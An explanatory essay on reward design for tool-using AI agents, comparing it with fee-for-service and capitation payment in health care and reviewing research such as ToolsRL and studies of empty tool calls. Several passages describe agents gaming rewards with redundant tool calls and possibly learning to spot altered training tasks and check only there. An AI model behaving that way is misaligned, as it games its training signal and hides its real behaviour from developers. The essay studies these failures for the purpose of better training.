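A batch of 256 tasks has a 97.5% chance of containing no missing backups, in which case the check appears to be an unnecessary step. Even a training run as long as the second stage of R1-Searcher would have a 44% chance of never including one.

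Training for longer wouldn't solve the problem under group standardization, which gives the loss of 500 no more influence than the cost of 0.01. For every update that favors making the check, 9,999 equally strong updates favor skipping it. Without the division by the standard deviation, the large loss would count in full and training would favor the check on average. But nearly all of that signal would come from rare, very large updates, which could make training unstable.

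A developer who knows the risk from accident records can instead give the agent 0.05 for checking that the backup exists. The agent then gains a net 0.04 on every task, whether or not the backup is missing. The credit should apply only once per task, and only if a program can confirm that the agent checked.

The developer also needs a reasonable estimate of the risk. The check is worthwhile only if backups are missing more than once in 50,000 tasks. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the check is worth only 0.005, which is too little to justify it, and the credit rewards an unnecessary step.

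Another option is to remove the backup from some training tasks so that the outcome reward favors checking. With standardization, however, the backup would have to be missing from more than half of the tasks in this example. The agent might also learn to recognize the altered tasks and check only in those.

### Fees for care that doctors provide too rarely

Preventive care poses a similar problem for doctors and dentists. As Birch explains, a dentist can't see whether prevention worked for a particular patient, because nobody knows when the disease would have appeared without it. Under fee-for-service, successful prevention also reduces the dentist's future income from fillings.

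Capitation should encourage prevention, because healthier patients need less treatment and leave the dentist time to enroll more people. In a British trial, children whose dentists had switched from fees to capitation had fewer fillings and extractions, and more of them received preventive advice. But the savings may take years, and by then the patient may have moved to another practice, whereas a fee for the preventive service pays the dentist immediately.

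Higher fees raised child immunization rates in the Cochrane review. Zwaagstra Salvado and colleagues summarize several other programs, with mixed results.

| Program | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination by age two, US health plan for people on low incomes | $100 per fully vaccinated child, plus $100 if on time | Higher rates than the comparison group in the fourth year |
| Vaccination and cancer screening, US community clinics | Up to $12,000 a year per doctor for meeting targets | No significant effect on vaccination, slight rise in screening |
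| HIV testing, Rwanda | $0.92 per person tested alone, $4.59 per couple | About 10 percentage points higher among people living as couples, no significant change among others |
| Hepatitis care, Taiwan | $3 per visit, plus $15 to $30 for further screening or early detection | 13% higher odds of receiving all three recommended services |

The form of the payment may explain some of the differences. A doctor who earns a bonus for reaching a vaccination target earns nothing extra for one more vaccination if the target is out of reach or already met, whereas a doctor paid a fee per child earns more for each one. In Rwanda, testing increased only among the group for which clinics could earn the larger fee.

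Fees seem to suit services that are easy to specify. Zwaagstra Salvado and colleagues conclude that they may work well for immunization but do less to encourage long-term management of chronic disease. Vaccination also has a natural limit because each child needs a fixed number of doses, whereas a fee for each scan has no such limit.

#### Blended payment

In health care, one form of blended payment combines a fee for selected services with capitation, a fixed payment per patient that covers everything else. If a vaccination costs a clinic $20, the clinic loses $20 on each one under capitation alone. If the insurer adds a $25 fee for vaccinations only, the clinic gains $5 on each but still has no financial reason to order unneeded scans. Dutch general practitioners receive both capitation and fees, plus a fixed sum for each patient with certain chronic diseases.

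There is little direct evidence for blending. In a Scottish trial, all the dentists received a fixed payment per patient, and some also received a fee for sealing children's back teeth against decay. The share of children with sealed teeth was 7.1 percentage points higher for dentists who received the fee, but this difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between practices, the difference was 9.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 17.8.

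Birch adds that the dentists who were paid the fee received more money in total. A larger capitation payment might have had the same effect, so the trial can't separate the effect of the payment method from that of the amount. The Cochrane reviewers who assessed the trial also judged it to have a high risk of bias.

### Practice with the tools first

A payer or developer can also reward actions for a while and then switch to outcomes. Taiwan's diabetes program first paid doctors for providing recommended care, then made part of the bonus depend on patients' results. A study cited by Zwaagstra Salvado and colleagues reported that blood sugar and cholesterol levels improved after the switch, although doctors did not order significantly more tests for either. Treatment may have improved for other reasons over the same years.

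In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) applied this order to an agent that can zoom into an image, rotate or flip it, and draw lines and points on it. In the first stage of their method, ToolsRL, the agent earns credit for using the tools correctly, not just for using them. The researchers knew the correct action because they had turned document images sideways themselves or had the location of each object. In the second stage, the agent earns credit only for the answer and its format.

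The first-stage reward for zooming deliberately penalizes unneeded area at a tenth of the usual rate. It resembles the chemistry agent's F1 reward but compares areas of the image. If the agent zooms in on a region that contains the whole target and is four times as large, ordinary F1 would be 0.40, while this version gives 0.87. The lower penalty raised accuracy on VisualProbe, another test of small details, from 42.9% to 46.3%. The average number of tool calls also rose, from 2.13 to 3.20.

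The reward averages the best result anywhere in the attempt with the result for the image that the agent names in its answer. When Dong and colleagues used only the best result, the agent made many redundant calls. By their formula, a useless call earns nothing but can't lower the best result, so the agent has the same reason to keep trying as the chemistry agent with the recall reward. Dong and colleagues instead say that this score rewards any tool call, however useless. When they used only the result for the named image, the agent used its tools sparingly and explored less.

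The early practice had a lasting effect. An agent trained only on answers stayed near one tool call per question, while the ToolsRL agent made three to five throughout the second stage, even though calls were no longer rewarded. Another experiment gave a bonus for correct attempts that used any tool.

| Test | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer reward and tool bonus | ToolsRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
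| Rotated or flipped documents | 50.2 | 62.6 | 71.1 | **77.3** |
| Rotated or flipped infographics | 53.8 | 60.0 | 59.1 | **61.4** |
| Infographics at low resolution | 50.9 | 60.2 | 62.5 | **71.0** |
| VisualProbe (small details) | 28.4 | 41.9 | 44.1 | **46.5** |
| TableVQA (questions about tables) | 66.2 | **70.6** | 68.3 | 70.2 |

The order of the rewards mattered. When the agent received the tool rewards and the answer reward together from the start, it scored 58.1 on the rotated documents, lower than with the answer reward alone. ToolsRL's first stage also added 200 training steps, so extra training may explain part of its advantage.

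### Skill or leftover habit?

The ToolsRL agent's continued tool calls don't show that they are useful. The second stage doesn't penalize each step, so the agent has little incentive to stop making calls that do no harm.

ToolsRL seems to have taught the agent both a useful skill and some wasteful tool use. The agent scored 14.7 points higher than the answer-only agent on rotated documents, which are hard to read without turning them. Its lead was only 1.4 points on rotated infographics, so the skill may not transfer well beyond the kind of document used in training. On questions about charts, the agent combined at least two kinds of tool in 95.6% of cases. Many of those calls were probably unnecessary, because it scored only 1.2 and 1.5 points higher than the answer-only agent on two chart tests, and slightly lower on TableVQA.

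#### Taking the tool away

The simplest test is to compare an agent's accuracy with and without its tools. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this at 21 points during the training of two models that could zoom in on images. The paper attributes more than 70% of the change in performance to abilities the models also had without the tool. In a further experiment, a simple bonus for tool calls mainly changed how often the models zoomed and did not produce lasting improvement on the questions they couldn't answer without zooming.

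*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual problems and found that, of those two agents solved with tools, 93.2% and 96.0% could also be solved without them. This count is somewhat generous, because it included a problem if either the same agent or a separately trained text-only model could solve it without tools.

#### Spoiling the results

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, which leaves the tool in place but makes its results useless by replacing every close-up an agent requests with a random part of the same image. On V*, the accuracy of an agent called DeepEyes barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.8%, so its close-ups contributed almost nothing. Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%.

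Mini-o3's accuracy fell partly because it often detected that the image was wrong and kept requesting another. It reached the call limit in 84.8% of its attempts. Forcing it to answer at that point restored some of the lost accuracy, but the result was still well below normal, which shows that Mini-o3 did use the image content.

The researchers suspect that training on outcomes alone produces empty tool calls. DeepEyes fits that theory poorly, because its reward, as Dong and colleagues describe it, included a bonus for correct attempts that used a tool. Rewarding the action in this way may have helped cause the model's empty calls.

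Other tests examine one call at a time by making the agent answer just before and just after it. *TACO* (2026) uses the difference between the two outcomes as the value of the call. *ToolGate* (2026) found that most calls left the immediate answer unchanged, and its filter reduced the average number of calls per task from 2.73 to 1.02.

However, a step can be useful even if it leaves the answer unchanged in a test. Two searches may help only when the agent runs both. The backup check would leave the result unchanged in 9,999 tasks out of 10,000, so a fair test of a safety check like this has to include the failures it is meant to catch.

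#### Comparing need with use

A developer could test ToolsRL with the paired design from *Spurious Tool Use*, showing the agent the same document upright and sideways. A skilled agent would rotate only the sideways copy. If the agent rotated both, the first stage of training would have taught it to rotate documents whether or not they need it. The developer could then corrupt the tool's output for the sideways copy to see whether the agent depends on the corrected image.

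The developer could also continue training with a small penalty for each step, as Zeng and colleagues did, and check whether accuracy holds as the number of calls falls. *R1-Searcher++* similarly gave extra reward to the correct attempts with the fewest searches. Across four tests, it averaged 1.61 searches per question, compared with 2.30 for R1-Searcher. A language model judged 55.2% of its answers correct, up from 52.9%, although word overlap with the reference answers was about the same.

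Some of R1-Searcher's searches were therefore probably unnecessary, but the first-stage bonus may not be the cause. In the same comparison, Search-R1, which had learned from answer rewards without a search bonus, averaged 3.42 searches. To isolate the effect of the bonus, a developer would have to choose a model that searches with or without the first stage and train it both ways, keeping everything else the same.
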